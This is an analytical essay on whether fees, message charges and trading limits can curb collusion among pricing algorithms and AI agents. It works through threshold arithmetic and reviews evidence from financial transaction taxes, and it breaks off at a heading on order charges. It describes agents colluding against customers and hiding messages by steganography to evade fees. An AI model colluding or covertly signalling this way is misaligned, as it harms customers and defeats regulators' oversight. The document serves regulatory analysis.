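# Fees and Frictions as Tools Against Collusion Among Automated Agents

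## Collusion between algorithms and what a fee can change

Algorithmic collusion is cooperation between pricing or trading programs that should compete, at the expense of the people who deal with them. Economists and competition authorities began to worry about it in the 2010s, as sellers handed more of their pricing to software. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 count in which more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their prices. The worry now extends to AI agents in general. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict as ways groups of such agents can fail, and places collusion in settings such as markets, where cooperation between the agents is unwelcome. One proposed remedy is a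 per-interaction cost, or friction, which is any charge or restriction that makes each trade, message or price change more expensive.

Suppose two online shops sell the same headphones. Each runs a program that checks the other's price every thirty seconds and can change its own, so the programs interact 2,880 times a day. The price has settled well above cost. Nobody at either shop has spoken to anyone at the other, and a regulator looks for an agreement and finds none. She considers charging a fee instead, such as a few cents per price change, per message between the programs, or per sale. Whether this would lower the price depends heavily on which fee she picks. Some would have no effect, and at least one would make the high price easier to sustain.

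### What counts as collusion

A supra-competitive price is one above the level that competition would produce. Collusion also requires a scheme of reward and punishment that sustains the price, as Harrington (2021) describes in *Tacit Collusion*. Under such a scheme, a firm that undercuts the shared price gains in the short run but loses in the long run, because its rivals stop cooperating.

High prices can arise without any threat of punishment, which matters to anyone designing a fee. A second-hand book about flies once reached a price of 24 million dollars on Amazon, apparently because two sellers' programs each set their price as a fixed multiple of the other's. If one program multiplies by 1.3 and the other by 0.99, the price rises by almost 29% every round without limit. *Algorithmic Pricing What Implications for Competition Policy?* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2019) points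 out that this is a poor way to make money. In a more serious example, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) simulated learning programs that choose how much to sell. The programs restricted output, which raised prices, and they restricted it even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory of earlier rounds. Because a program without memory cannot punish anyone, Calvano and colleagues doubt that this was collusion and suspect that the programs had failed to learn their best strategy. A fee that works by weakening punishment would probably not change prices of this kind.

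Tacit collusion is collusion that the parties reach without communicating about it. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) remark in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, that "tacit coordination" would be the better legal term, because it need not involve anything a court would call collusion. American courts look for an agreement, which the Supreme Court described in 1946 as, among other things, a "meeting of minds". In 2015 American and British authorities successfully challenged software that online poster sellers had allegedly used to coordinate their prices, but in that case they could pursue the people who had designed it for that purpose. When two programs arrive at high prices by trial and error, there is no comparable evidence that anyone planned the outcome. A fee is appealing partly because a regulator can levy it without proving an agreement.

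### How a pricing program learns

Much of the research on algorithmic collusion uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. For a pricing program the situation might be the pair of prices that the two firms charged last round, and the action is its own next price. With ten possible prices there are 100 situations and ten actions in each, so the program keeps a table of 1,000 estimates. After every round it revises one of them:

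$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(\pi + \delta\,Q_{\text{next}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the program has just earned, and $Q_{\text{next}}$ is the highest estimate in the table for its new situation. The discount factor $\delta$ is the weight on next period's profit, and the learning rate $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one round's experience moves the estimate. If the old estimate is 100, the profit is 6, the best next estimate is 110, $\delta = 0.95$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, then the new estimate is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (6 + 0.95 × 110), or 101.05.

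The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate. With some small probability it picks a price at random, because otherwise it would never discover that a price it had rated poorly was good. Learning is slow because each round updates only one estimate, and each estimate needs many updates. In a market, learning also isn't guaranteed to reach a sensible result, because the rival is learning too, which keeps changing the value of any given price. Even so, the programs that Calvano and colleagues simulated settled on high prices and punished undercutting.

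A fee can affect such a program only through $\pi$. If the shop's owner pays the fee from a separate budget and leaves it out of the profit figure the program receives, the program will price as before.

### The patience threshold

Whether collusion can last depends on how two firms weigh a quick gain against a long loss. Let $C$ be a firm's profit per period while both collude, $D$ its profit in the one period in which it undercuts a rival who is still charging the high price, and $N$ its profit when both compete. Suppose that after any undercutting both firms compete for good. A firm that keeps colluding earns $C + \delta C + \delta^2 C + \dots$, which adds up to $C/(1-\delta)$. A firm that undercuts earns $D$ once and $N$ in every later period. Colluding is at least as good if

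$$\frac{C}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; D + \frac{\delta N}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying through by $1-\delta$ gives $C \ge D - \delta(D-N)$, and rearranging gives the condition that Azacis and Collie (2017), in *Taxation and the sustainability of collusion*, state in general form:

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{D-C}{D-N}$$

The right-hand side is the patience threshold, the lowest weight on next period's profit at which colluding beats undercutting. The numerator is the extra profit from undercutting, and the denominator is the drop in profit from the period of undercutting to the punishment. A low threshold means that even impatient firms can collude.

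For example, suppose a firm earns 10 when it undercuts, 6 when both collude, 2 when both compete, and 0 when its rival undercuts it. The threshold is then (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5, so a firm that values next period's profit at least half as much as this period's will stick to the high price.

Under the formula, anything that cuts the profit from colluding raises the threshold and makes collusion harder, while anything that cuts the profit from undercutting or from competing lowers the threshold and makes collusion easier. Many charges cut more than one of these profits, so one has to calculate the net effect.

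A threshold of this sort only marks where collusion is possible. Firms above it may still compete, and Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory is of little help in predicting whether a given industry will actually reach a collusive price.

### What each charge does to the threshold

The regulator in the headphone market can choose from four kinds of charge. A standing charge, like a licence fee, is due every period whatever the firms do. A price-change cost is a charge on changing a posted price, or a limit on doing so. A message fee is a charge on each communication. A trade fee is a charge on each completed sale, called a transaction tax when a government levies it. The worked example below covers the first three.

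| Charge | Colluding | Undercutting | Competing | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Standing charge of 1 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Price-change cost of 2 | 6 | 8 | 0 in the first period, then 2 | 0.27 |
| Message fee of 1 every period | 5 | 9 | 2 | 0.57 |
| Message fee of 3 every period | 3 | 7 | 2 | 0.80 |

A standing charge $f$ reduces all three profits by the same amount, so it cancels out of the threshold: $[(D-f)-(C-f)]/[(D-f)-(N-f)] = (D-C)/(D-N)$. The regulator collects money without changing the incentive to collude, at least while the charge stays below 2. Above 2, firms that compete lose money, and closing down becomes one of their options.

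**Price-change cost.** Here the sign goes the wrong way. Colluding firms leave their prices alone and pay nothing. The undercutter pays 2 to cut its price, and pays 2 again a period later when the price war begins and it has to come down to the competitive level. It earns 8, then 0, then 2 in every period after that. Colluding is at least as good if

$$\frac{6}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 8 + 0\cdot\delta + \frac{2\delta^2}{1-\delta}$$

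Multiplying by $1-\delta$ and collecting terms gives $\delta^2 - 4\delta + 1 \le 0$, which holds when $\delta$ is at least $2-\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.27. If the undercutter moves directly to the competitive price, it pays the charge only once. Assuming it still earns 10 before the charge, the threshold is then one third, which is also below one half. At a charge of 4, the undercutter earns no more than it would have by colluding, so it has no incentive to undercut.

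The charge would weaken collusion if it deterred an undercut firm from retaliating, but at these numbers it is too small to do so. The undercut firm is earning 0. If it pays the charge of 2 to retaliate, it earns 2 a period, so it breaks even in the first period and gains in every later one. At a patience of 0.95, a stream of 2 a period is worth 40, so the charge would have to exceed 40 to deter retaliation. The charge does burden colluders in two ways that the example leaves out. They must pay it to raise their prices in the first place, and again whenever costs or demand change and the collusive price has to follow. The second burden could matter a good deal in a market with very unstable costs.

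**Message fee.** Suppose that the two firms can hold the high price only if they exchange messages every period, and each pays $m$ for its own. The colluder earns $6-m$. The undercutter sends its message as usual, to avoid suspicion, and then cheats, for $10-m$. Once the firms compete they stop talking and earn 2. The threshold is

$$\frac{(10-m)-(6-m)}{(10-m)-2} = \frac{4}{8-m}$$

which is 0.57 at $m = 1$, 0.8 at $m = 3$ and 1 at $m = 4$, where the fee has eaten the whole gain from colluding. (If the undercutter can skip its message without giving itself away, the threshold is $(4+m)/8$ and rises somewhat faster at first.) For a sense of scale, Ivaldi and colleagues calculate that in a market for identical goods the arrival of a third competitor raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.67. In the example it takes a fee of 2, half the gain from colluding, to do the same.

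A recurring message fee can deter collusion, but for patient firms it has to be very large. At a patience of 0.95, collusion survives until $m$ reaches about 3.79, or 95% of the gain per period. If the firms need to communicate only once, the fee is close to useless. Colluding brings 4 more per period than competing, which at a patience of 0.95 is worth 4/0.05 = 80 in total, so only a fee above 80, twenty times the gain from a single period, would deter the message. Below that, the firms pay once and the patience needed to sustain collusion remains 0.5. The economist Barbara McCutcheon has even argued that costly meetings can stabilize a cartel, because members who cannot cheaply meet again cannot talk each other out of a punishment.

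**Trade fee.** The textbook case is a duopoly in which two firms sell identical goods at the same constant unit cost. Competition drives the price down to cost, so $N = 0$. Colluding firms split a total profit $\pi$, and a firm that shaves its price slightly takes all of it. The threshold is

$$\frac{\pi - \pi/2}{\pi - 0} = \frac{1}{2}$$

A trade fee raises both firms' unit cost, which makes $\pi$ smaller and raises the competitive price by the amount of the fee. But $\pi$ drops out of the fraction, so buyers pay more while collusion becomes neither easier nor harder. Ivaldi and colleagues make the same point about market size.

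Outside the textbook case, a trade fee can move the threshold if it changes the three profits in different proportions. Azacis and Collie compare a tax per unit with a percentage tax that leads to the same price, among firms that choose how much to produce. When unit costs are constant, the two taxes give the same threshold because the relative profits from colluding, cheating and competing are the same under both. When unit costs rise with output, the percentage tax gives the lower threshold, which makes collusion easier. They do not compare either tax with no tax, and their results give no reason to expect a trade fee to reliably prevent collusion.

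### Slowing the programs down

A regulator can also limit how often sellers change their prices, for example to once a day, without charging for each change. If a program can respond to a price cut within thirty seconds, the seller that made the cut gains from it for only thirty seconds, which is hardly worthwhile. The legal scholars Ezrachi, Stucke and Mehra have argued on these grounds that pricing software makes collusion more likely. If so, slower responses should make it more rewarding to undercut a collusive price.

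Fixing prices for longer makes undercutting more attractive, but only very slightly. If patience reflects only the interest rate, then at 5% a year a firm that sets one price a day has a discount factor of about 0.9999 from one day to the next. With one price a month it is about 0.996, and with one price a year about 0.95, all far above the threshold of one half. Ivaldi and colleagues adjust the threshold instead. If firms fix their prices for $T$ periods at a time, the threshold per period is $(1/2)^{1/T}$. For prices fixed for thirty days, it is 0.977 per day, still well below the firms' daily discount factor of about 0.9999. At 5% interest, prices would have to stay fixed for about fourteen years before undercutting became profitable.

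Delay matters more if the market may not last. Suppose there is an even chance each year that a new entrant or a new product wipes out both firms' profits. A firm that sets one price a year then has an effective patience of 0.95 times 0.5, or about 0.48, just under the threshold. With daily prices, the same firm would be at 0.998. This may partly explain why the US government buys vaccines in bulk to undo collusion among suppliers, a practice that Ivaldi and colleagues cite as an illustration without measuring its effect on prices. Each contract is larger, so a bidder gains more by undercutting, and the next contract is further off, so retaliation comes later. With a yearly auction, the interest rate alone would leave patience at 0.95, so if bulk buying works, it is probably because each contract is larger and the next one is uncertain.

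The programmer sets a Q-learning program's discount factor as a fixed number per round. If it is 0.95, it stays 0.95 whether a round lasts a second or a week, so a rule that lengthens rounds does not change it.

### When firms see each other only through noise

Everything so far assumes that a firm sees at once when its rival has cheated, but often it does not. A supplier can cheat by giving private discounts without changing its list price, and the other firm notices only that its sales are low, which might be bad luck. Colluding firms then need a rule, such as starting a price war of limited length after any period of low sales, and these wars will sometimes start when nobody has cheated. In the simple version that Ivaldi and colleagues present, demand sometimes vanishes for a period, and if such periods make up more than half the total, collusion cannot be sustained however patient the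 firms are.

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, separated three changes that people tend to lump together: a lower interest rate, a shorter period over which actions stay fixed, and a shorter delay before information arrives. All three help cooperation in the same way when partners see each other's actions perfectly. When they see them only imperfectly, a lower interest rate still helps, but shortening the period or the delay reduces the scope for cooperation if the interest rate is low.

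In *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, Sannikov and Skrzypacz model two firms that sell identical goods and choose how much to produce. Neither firm sees the other's output, but both see a market price that depends on total supply plus random noise, which arrives continuously, with no sudden jumps. They prove that as the time between moves shrinks to zero, the most the firms can earn falls to the competitive level.

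In their numerical example, the average price under full collusion is 0.5. A firm that cheats in the most profitable way lowers it to 0.375, a fall of 0.125. The noise in the price has a standard deviation of 0.03 when averaged over a year, so a year of cheating lowers the average price by about four standard deviations. Over a single day the standard deviation is 0.57, and the fall is only about a fifth of that. Firms that act on daily prices must therefore either ignore cheating or start price wars when no one has cheated. Shorter periods also reduce the gain from cheating, which helps the colluders, but false alarms become less frequent more slowly than the gain shrinks. As the periods approach zero length, the false alarms cost more than collusion brings in.

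An agreement to wait and judge a whole month at once would break down because neither firm can trust the other to hold its output down until the month ends. A firm that has seen high prices in the first half of the month knows that it will probably pass the test, so it raises its output. Its rival expects this and raises its own output earlier.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz find that, at an interest rate of 10% and 100 moves a year, firms can earn profits at most 1.5% above the competitive level, compared with 12.5% under full collusion. Very rare moves also hurt a cartel, because punishment comes late, so the best pace for it lies somewhere in between. In their example, a regulator that slows the firms from 100 moves a year towards one a year therefore raises what they can earn by colluding. The cartel in lysine, an amino acid, seems to have slowed its own pace. It first tried to police a target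 price, but this failed because members could see that the price was low but not who was responsible. It then had a trade association collect each company's output every month, and a company that sold more than its share had to buy from those that had sold less.

Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019), in *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, tested the theory in a laboratory and measured collusion directly, as choices to hold back output. Pairs of students saw only a noisy price and could change their output every period, every second period or every third. The experimenters set the parameters so that, in theory, collusion could last only at the middle pace. The rate of collusion was about 25% among students who could not communicate, with no clear relation to pace, and about 70% among those who could chat for two minutes before each game. Communication had a far larger effect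 than pace. With chat, the initial spell of joint collusion lasted 5.9 periods on average at the middle pace, against 2.9 at the fastest and 3.1 at the slowest. That fits the theory, but games at the middle pace also happened to run longer, and once the experimenters allowed for this, the difference from the fastest pace was no longer statistically significant. Players at the fastest pace were also the most likely to use the chat to ask each other for patience after a bad price, which is sensible when a bad price may be a false alarm.

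Bigoni and colleagues describe an experiment by Friedman and Oprea that supports the older intuition in cases where players can see each other's moves. The median rate of cooperation reached 90% when players could adjust almost continuously, and was close to zero when they could adjust only once.

The headphone shops post their prices on the open web, so they fit the visible case, where a daily limit would do little harm or good. Wholesale markets with private discounts are closer to the noisy case, where the same limit could help the colluders. The proofs for the noisy case assume that firms draw the best possible inference from each price, and Calvano and colleagues, in their survey, consider it an open question whether the result carries over to algorithms.

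### Fewer, larger and hidden exchanges

The thresholds above assume that the firms' conduct stays fixed and only its cost changes. Real firms can respond to a fee with substitution, which means moving activity from what is charged to what is not by changing the venue, instrument, size, time or channel. A fee on interactions encourages three forms of substitution.

Colluders can weaken the effect of a message fee by communicating less often. In the worked example, a fee of 3 on a message every period raises the threshold to 0.8. If one message can settle prices for ten periods, the number of messages falls by 90%, and the same fee costs the equivalent of only 0.37 a period at a patience of 0.95. The threshold then falls most of the way back to its level without the fee.

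Traders can also make each exchange larger. A flat charge of 1 per trade comes to 0.1 a unit on a trade of ten units and 0.001 a unit on a trade of a thousand, so traders have a reason to bundle. A percentage fee removes that reason. Bundling is not always bad for the customer, as the vaccine contracts suggest, but there the buyer chose the size of the deal to tempt bidders into undercutting, whereas sellers who bundle to save on a fee are not trying to encourage competition.

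Agents can also avoid a fee by moving the exchange to a private channel or into a signal that nobody charges for. Hammond and colleagues list steganography, the hiding of one message inside another that looks innocent, alongside markets as a form that collusion between AI agents can take, and proposals to charge agents for their messages have to account for it. A posted price can also carry a signal. Tacit collusion is the extreme case because there is no message to charge for. In all three forms, the number of recorded exchanges falls while the customer may go on paying the same price. Finding out whether collusion also fell requires data on the gap between price and cost, or on what rivals do after one firm cuts its price, and studies of trading activity seldom contain either.

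## Taxes on share and currency trades

Governments have taxed share trades for decades, and economists have had good data for studying the effects. The data cover how many shares changed hands, how much prices swung (volatility), and the spread, which is the gap between the buying price and the selling price. None of their studies measured collusion, but they can show whether a small fee on trades reduces frequent interaction and where the activity goes instead.

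### Tobin's proposal

In 1972 the American economist James Tobin proposed an international tax on currency trades. In a 1978 address, reprinted as *A Proposal for Monetary Reform* (Tobin, 2003), he recalled that the idea "fell like a stone in a deep well" and made the case for it again. He thought that money moved between currencies far more easily than goods or workers moved between countries. If a central bank set interest rates lower than its neighbours did, say to reduce unemployment, funds would leave for other currencies. Tobin wanted to "throw some sand in the wheels" of the money markets by taxing every conversion of one currency into another, in proportion to the amount converted. He wanted the tax to give governments back some control over their own economies, not to prevent collusion.

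Someone who moves money into another currency and back pays the tax twice, so at a rate of 1% the round trip costs 2%. Tobin calculated that the foreign interest rate has to be 2 points higher to make the trip worthwhile if the money stays abroad for a year, and 8 points higher for three-month deposits, since the investor could make four such trips a year. By the same arithmetic, a one-week trip needs an advantage of 104 points a year, while a ten-year stay needs only 0.2. A flat rate therefore weighs most on the people who trade most often, without the tax collector having to find out why anyone is trading.

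Tobin expected "ingenious patterns of evasion", but he thought the tax would still deter trading because evasion would cost money too. He also concluded, reluctantly, that the tax would have to cover payments for goods and services, since traders could otherwise disguise a financial deal as an import.

### The argument over speculation

In 1989 the debate turned to share markets, when Joseph Stiglitz argued that much fast trading is a wasteful race. In his example, which Entrepreneur's *Reining in the Speculators* retells, people are leisurely picking up the $100 bills at their feet until a newcomer starts running around them and grabbing the bills. Everyone then has to sprint, and the same money gets picked up with more effort. A trader who learns news a few minutes early and trades on it likewise gains at other people's expense and creates nothing. Stiglitz also held that markets contain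 too many noise traders, people whose trades reflect no information and make prices swing for no good reason.

*When Financial Markets Work Too Well* (1989), by Lawrence and Victoria Summers, proposed a tax on American share trades. It argued that the tax would curb short-term speculation and keep resources from drifting into finance, and that these benefits would probably outweigh the harm from lower liquidity (the ease with which people can buy or sell without moving the price).

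The dispute is mainly about the size of that cost. Colliard and Hoffmann (2017), in *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity*, separate two effects. If the tax mostly drives out noise traders, the remaining trades carry more information and prices improve. But all traders, including uninformed ones, make it easier for others to trade. When traders leave, correcting a wrong price costs more, so fewer people do it, and volatility may rise. In a 1936 passage that *Mostly Good Robin Hood* (2025) quotes, John Maynard Keynes thought a transaction tax might be the most useful reform available against speculation, but worried that investors who could not easily sell would be slower to invest.

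Theory alone can't settle which effect is larger. Some evidence against the tax comes from *Speculative Investors and Tobin's Tax in the Housing Market*, which examines a policy that raised trading costs in a part of the housing market with many speculators. Speculative trading fell substantially, as intended, but volatility rose and prices became less informative, probably because more well-informed speculators withdrew than destabilizing ones.

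The tax may also deter the wrong short-term trades. Davidson (1997), in *Are Grains of Sand in the Wheels of International Finance Sufficient*, argued that a Tobin tax of the usual size would hardly deter short-term currency speculation and would probably do more to deter real trade and arbitrage (buying where the price is low and selling where it is higher). A 2% charge on the round trip won't stop someone who expects a currency to lose 10% this week, but it will stop an arbitrageur who hopes to earn 0.05%. The effect depends on the size of the fee relative to the gain from a single trade, so the tax deters frequent traders only to the extent that their gains per trade are small.

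*Why the Tobin Tax Can Be Stabilizing*, a paper from the Levy Economics Institute, offers a different defence, attributing the tax's benefit to slower reactions to price changes rather than lower volume. That may be right about panics in currency markets, but slower reactions have no clear benefit against collusion. They can even help a cartel whose members have only noisy information about each other's conduct.

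### What 0.2% costs

France began taxing share purchases at 0.2% in 2012. An investor who replaces a €10,000 portfolio once a year pays €20. One who replaces it every trading day, about 250 times a year, and tops it up to €10,000 each time pays €5,000. Without the top-ups, the tax reduces the portfolio by about 39% over the year.

| How often the investor replaces the portfolio | Tax per year, as a share of its value |
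|---|---|
| Every ten years | 0.02% |
| Once a year | 0.2% |
| Once a month | 2.4% |
| Once a week | 10.4% |
| Every trading day, holding overnight | 50% |
| Every trading day, selling before the close | 0 |

The last row reflects a French rule that taxes only a buyer's net purchases of a share at the end of the day, so purchases and sales within the day cancel out. The tax therefore spares traders who buy and sell within the day, although it ought to weigh most on the fastest traders. It also gives someone who would have held a share for three days a reason to sell it on the day they buy it.

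### London, contracts for difference and warrants

Sweden taxed share trades from 1984 to 1991. *Dodging Robin Hood* (Coelho, 2014) summarizes the best-known study of the tax, by Steven Umlauf (1993). After a 1986 reform of the tax, trading on the Stockholm exchange fell by 60%, and trading in the affected companies moved to London. The companies' market value fell by 5.3% after the announcement. Investors in London were still trading the same Swedish shares, so the fall in Stockholm is a poor measure of how much their total trading fell.

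Britain charges a stamp duty of 0.5% on share transfers. The duty applies to a change of ownership, so investors looked for a way to gain from a share without owning it. Flanagan (2013), in the trade-press article *FTT Falters as Buy Side Moves Liquidity From Affected Markets*, describes the contract for difference as one of the instruments the industry developed for this purpose. The seller of such a contract pays the buyer any rise in the share's price after signing, and the buyer pays the seller any fall. On a £10,000 position, a 10% rise earns the buyer £1,000, the same as owning the share would, without the £50 stamp duty. As the economics blog Money and Banking (2015) explains, people will shift to whichever instrument is taxed least if several offer the same risk and payoff. A government can extend the tax to derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on that of another asset,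 but it then has to decide each contract's taxable value.

On 30 May 2007, during a boom, China's government tripled the stamp tax on share trades from 0.2% to 0.6%. The tax did not cover warrants, which are rights to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. In *The Whack-a-Mole Game*, Cai, He and colleagues (2021) followed nearly 13 million investor accounts and found that speculation had moved from shares to warrants, even though the two are not close equivalents, and had made a bubble in the warrant market worse.

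*Did a Stamp Duty Hike in China's Stock Market Turn into Whack-A-Mole*, an article from CUHK Business School in Hong Kong, where one of the researchers teaches, describes trading in put warrants before and after the tax rose. Put warrants are rights to sell shares at a fixed price, and five were on the market at the time. They had almost no value as rights to sell, because the boom had left share prices far above the fixed prices. The average account had traded put warrants 0.08 times before the tax rose and 1.21 times afterwards. Trading volume in the five warrants rose nearly fortyfold, from 28.3 billion yuan to 1,086 billion, and their prices rose by 2.4 yuan on average. Share prices paused for about a month and then climbed to a record in October.

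The tax may not have been the only cause. Share prices opened about 7% lower after the announcement, and put warrants gain value when shares fall, so worried shareholders might have bought them as insurance. Cai and colleagues doubt this, because the warrants were too far from paying out to work as insurance. They also checked whether a market slump could have had the same effect by looking at five days outside the period of the tax change. On those days, an average of about 5,200 people traded put warrants for the first time, far fewer than after the tax increase.

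A put warrant and a share have almost opposite payoffs, so they were substitutes only for people who wanted to gamble, not for anyone who wanted to own part of a company. To predict where activity will move, a regulator therefore has to know what people used the taxed instrument for, not just which instruments resemble it.

### The French tax of 2012

France designed its tax with some of these episodes in mind. From 1 August 2012, buyers paid 0.2% on shares of companies with headquarters in France and a market value above €1 billion, which covered 109 companies that year. The tax applied wherever the trade took place, so investors could not avoid it by trading in London. For the first four months they could still avoid it by buying American depositary receipts, which trade in the United States and represent shares held by a bank. After that, the tax covered those receipts too.

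Besides trades that cancelled out within the day, the law exempted market makers, who continuously offer to buy and sell and earn the spread, and nearly all derivatives, including contracts for difference. A separate levy on traders who cancelled most of their orders raised no money.

Colliard and Hoffmann compared the change in trading of taxed French shares with the change in similar untaxed shares. Trading volume in the taxed shares fell by about 10% on average. The most active shares, in which the Euronext exchange pays high-frequency traders rebates for supplying quotes, were barely affected. In the other taxed shares, volume fell by about 20%, and it became noticeably harder to trade at a good price.

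High-frequency traders use programs that place and withdraw orders within fractions of a second. They usually end the day owning what they owned in the morning, so they were effectively exempt from the tax, but their activity fell by 35%, more than any other group's. Colliard and Hoffmann attribute this partly to wider spreads, which made it more expensive for the programs to trade at the prices on offer. The investors who did pay the tax also traded less, which gave the programs fewer opportunities to act as intermediaries between buyers and sellers. A fee can therefore reduce a trading program's profit even when someone else pays it.

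The tax changed the mix of investors as its advocates had predicted. Institutions that traded a lot reduced their holdings of French shares, those that traded little increased theirs, and investors traded their portfolios less often. But Colliard and Hoffmann found no sign that the market worked better as a result. Their evidence favours the opponents' account, in which lower volume reduces liquidity, although the damage in the most active shares was slight.

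Official bodies reached milder conclusions. In an early comparison with Dutch shares, the ECB (2013), the euro area's central bank, found no lasting effect on spreads or intraday volatility, which it attributed to the exemption for market makers. The AMF (2017), France's market regulator, published a study that describes the effect of existing taxes on liquidity and stability as negligible. These findings conflict less with Colliard and Hoffmann's than they appear to, because the average across all taxed shares can change little even when market quality worsens for the less liquid ones.

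### How investors avoided it

Coelho divides the ways of avoiding the tax into three channels. Investors can move their money out of the taxed shares altogether. They can change when they trade, by buying before the tax starts or by trading less often afterwards. Or they can get the same exposure through another venue or instrument.

Investors changed the timing of their trades substantially. Turnover on the French exchange fell by 24% when the tax came in. Coelho attributes 6 points of this to purchases brought forward and 18 points to a lasting reduction. Outside the exchange, where dealers negotiate trades privately, volume fell by 45% but had recovered by September. She found no sign of a large move into American depositary receipts, so the kind of migration that drew trading away from the Stockholm exchange seems to have had little effect. When Italy introduced its own tax in 2013 and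 taxed private trades at about twice the rate of exchange trades, private trading fell by 85% and stayed low, which suggests that investors readily change venue when the rates differ.

About 80% of the fall in French turnover came from fewer trades, and about 20% from smaller ones. The number of trades fell by roughly a fifth, and the average trade shrank by about 5%. This is unsurprising, because a percentage tax gives investors no reason to bundle their trades.

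Coelho could not measure the move into contracts for difference, because dealers sold them privately and did not have to report them. This is a serious gap, since the contracts were the most obvious way around the tax, and the figures for share trading don't show whether an investor stopped trading or continued through a dealer.

Coelho's 2014 draft gives an elasticity of −135 for high-frequency trading, the most striking and least reliable number in her work. An elasticity is the percentage change in an activity for each 1% rise in its cost. The abstract of a later version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Against a financial transactions tax* (2015), gives about −9. At −9, a tax that raises the cost of trading by 1% reduces turnover by 9%, which is still a very strong response.

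The draft reached its figure by assuming that high-frequency traders made up 40% of exchange volume, that trading cost everyone 3% of a share's value, and that these traders responded only to the 0.01% levy on cancelled orders. The levy would then raise the cost of trading by a third of 1%, so an elasticity of −135 implies a 45% fall in high-frequency trading. But if high-frequency traders left mainly because others were trading less, as Colliard and Hoffmann found, the draft divides a large fall by a charge that had little to do with it. Coelho treats the figure as an upper bound, since these traders' costs are much lower than 3%. High-frequency trading seems very sensitive to costs, but neither number is reliable enough to set a fee.

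Avoidance also reduced revenue. The French government had expected €530 million for the last months of 2012 but, by Coelho's figures, received about €250 million. She attributes €166 million of the €280 million shortfall, or 59%, to the fall in trading. Colliard and Hoffmann report receipts of only €198 million, in which case the same €166 million would account for about half of the shortfall.

### A smaller effect in the long run

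The French parliament passed the tax in March 2012, more than four months before it took effect, so investors who planned to buy shares that autumn could buy them in July instead. Trading was then unusually high in July and unusually low in August, and comparing the two months overstates the tax's effect.

Eichfelder, Noack and Noth (2022), in *The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes on Stock Markets*, estimated these temporary effects separately, using large companies traded in London and Frankfurt for comparison. They found clear evidence of early buying. In the long run, trading in the most active taxed shares did not fall significantly. Trading in the less active ones fell by 10% to 14%, though this fall was not statistically significant in their main specification. The less active shares made up only about a quarter of the volume, so the average fall was about 3%.

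They also found that some trading had moved to French shares below the €1 billion threshold, especially those that were cheap to trade. Earlier studies that used untaxed French shares as a comparison group would therefore overstate how much the tax reduced trading. If an investor moves from a taxed share to an untaxed one, the move counts twice, once as a loss in the taxed group and once as a gain in the comparison group.

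Early buying may not explain all of the difference from Colliard and Hoffmann's results, since they allowed for an unusual August and looked for early buying without finding it. The lasting fall was probably between 3% and 10%. Eichfelder and colleagues found weak evidence that the tax reduced volatility over longer periods, a benefit that most earlier work had missed. They think the tax did little harm largely because it exempted so much. It raised between €697 million and €964 million a year from 2013 to 2017, compared with the €1.5 billion the government had first expected.

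France raised the rate to 0.3% in 2017 and to 0.4% on 1 April 2025. The evidence on the latest increase comes from *Financial Transaction Tax* (2025), a study by AMAFI, the French financial-markets industry association, which has long argued that the tax makes French companies less competitive. The study compares 118 taxed French shares with large companies in Germany, Spain, Italy and Britain, and estimates that the increase reduced trading volume by about 13%. It found no significant change in spreads or volatility.

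AMAFI calls the fall in volume statistically significant, but it is significant only at the loose 10% level. The standard error is 7 points, so the estimate is consistent with anything from almost no effect to a fall of about 27%. The United States also announced sweeping tariffs within days of the tax increase, and markets everywhere became turbulent. AMAFI acknowledges that it cannot attribute the fall to the tax alone. But trading in smaller French companies, which the tax does not cover, kept growing over the same months, so a general loss of interest in French shares is a less likely explanation.

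### What carries over to collusion

The French results support the idea that a trade fee reduces frequent interaction, but the French tax did not apply to most interaction between machines. A fee on every trade between programs, without netting or exemptions, would probably reduce activity much more. It would not necessarily reduce collusion, because a trade fee can prevent many sales without changing the patience threshold.

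The data on spreads come closest to measuring a price that traders could collude over. Market makers charge for their services through the spread, so colluding market makers would keep it wide. Thin trading also widens it, because market makers wait longer to find the other side of a trade and bear more risk in the meantime. Colliard and Hoffmann attribute the wider French spreads to lower volume, and none of the studies tested whether competition among market makers had changed. A regulator who saw spreads widen after a fee was introduced could not tell from that alone whether the fee had weakened a cartel, strengthened one or just reduced trading.

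A fee may strengthen collusion. The most useful trader in a colluding market is the one who undercuts the others, often for a very small margin, and a fee that is trivial for everyone else may drive that trader out. With fewer competitors, the patience threshold falls and the remaining traders can collude more easily. This is only an inference, because the share-tax studies did not count competitors. But the 35% fall among exempt traders suggests that exempting useful participants would not fully protect them.

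Colluding programs are harder to stop from switching to substitutes than investors are. France could stop investors from avoiding its tax by trading in London because a share has a recorded owner, and Euroclear France, which settles French share trades, can collect the tax when the owner changes. To avoid the tax, investors needed a dealer willing to sell them a contract that tracked the share's price. Colluding programs need only a signal that they can all read, and no central record exists of every signal they exchange.

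## Charges on orders and cancellations in high-frequency trading

A stock exchange has a central record of traders' signals because every order, amendment and cancellation passes through its computers. The exchange or its regulator can therefore charge for each one. Such charges began in Italy, France, Norway and Canada in 2012 and 2013, and they are the closest existing equivalent to a message fee on automated agents. The economists who evaluated them measured message traffic and the cost of trading but did not measure collusion.

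### Orders that come to nothing

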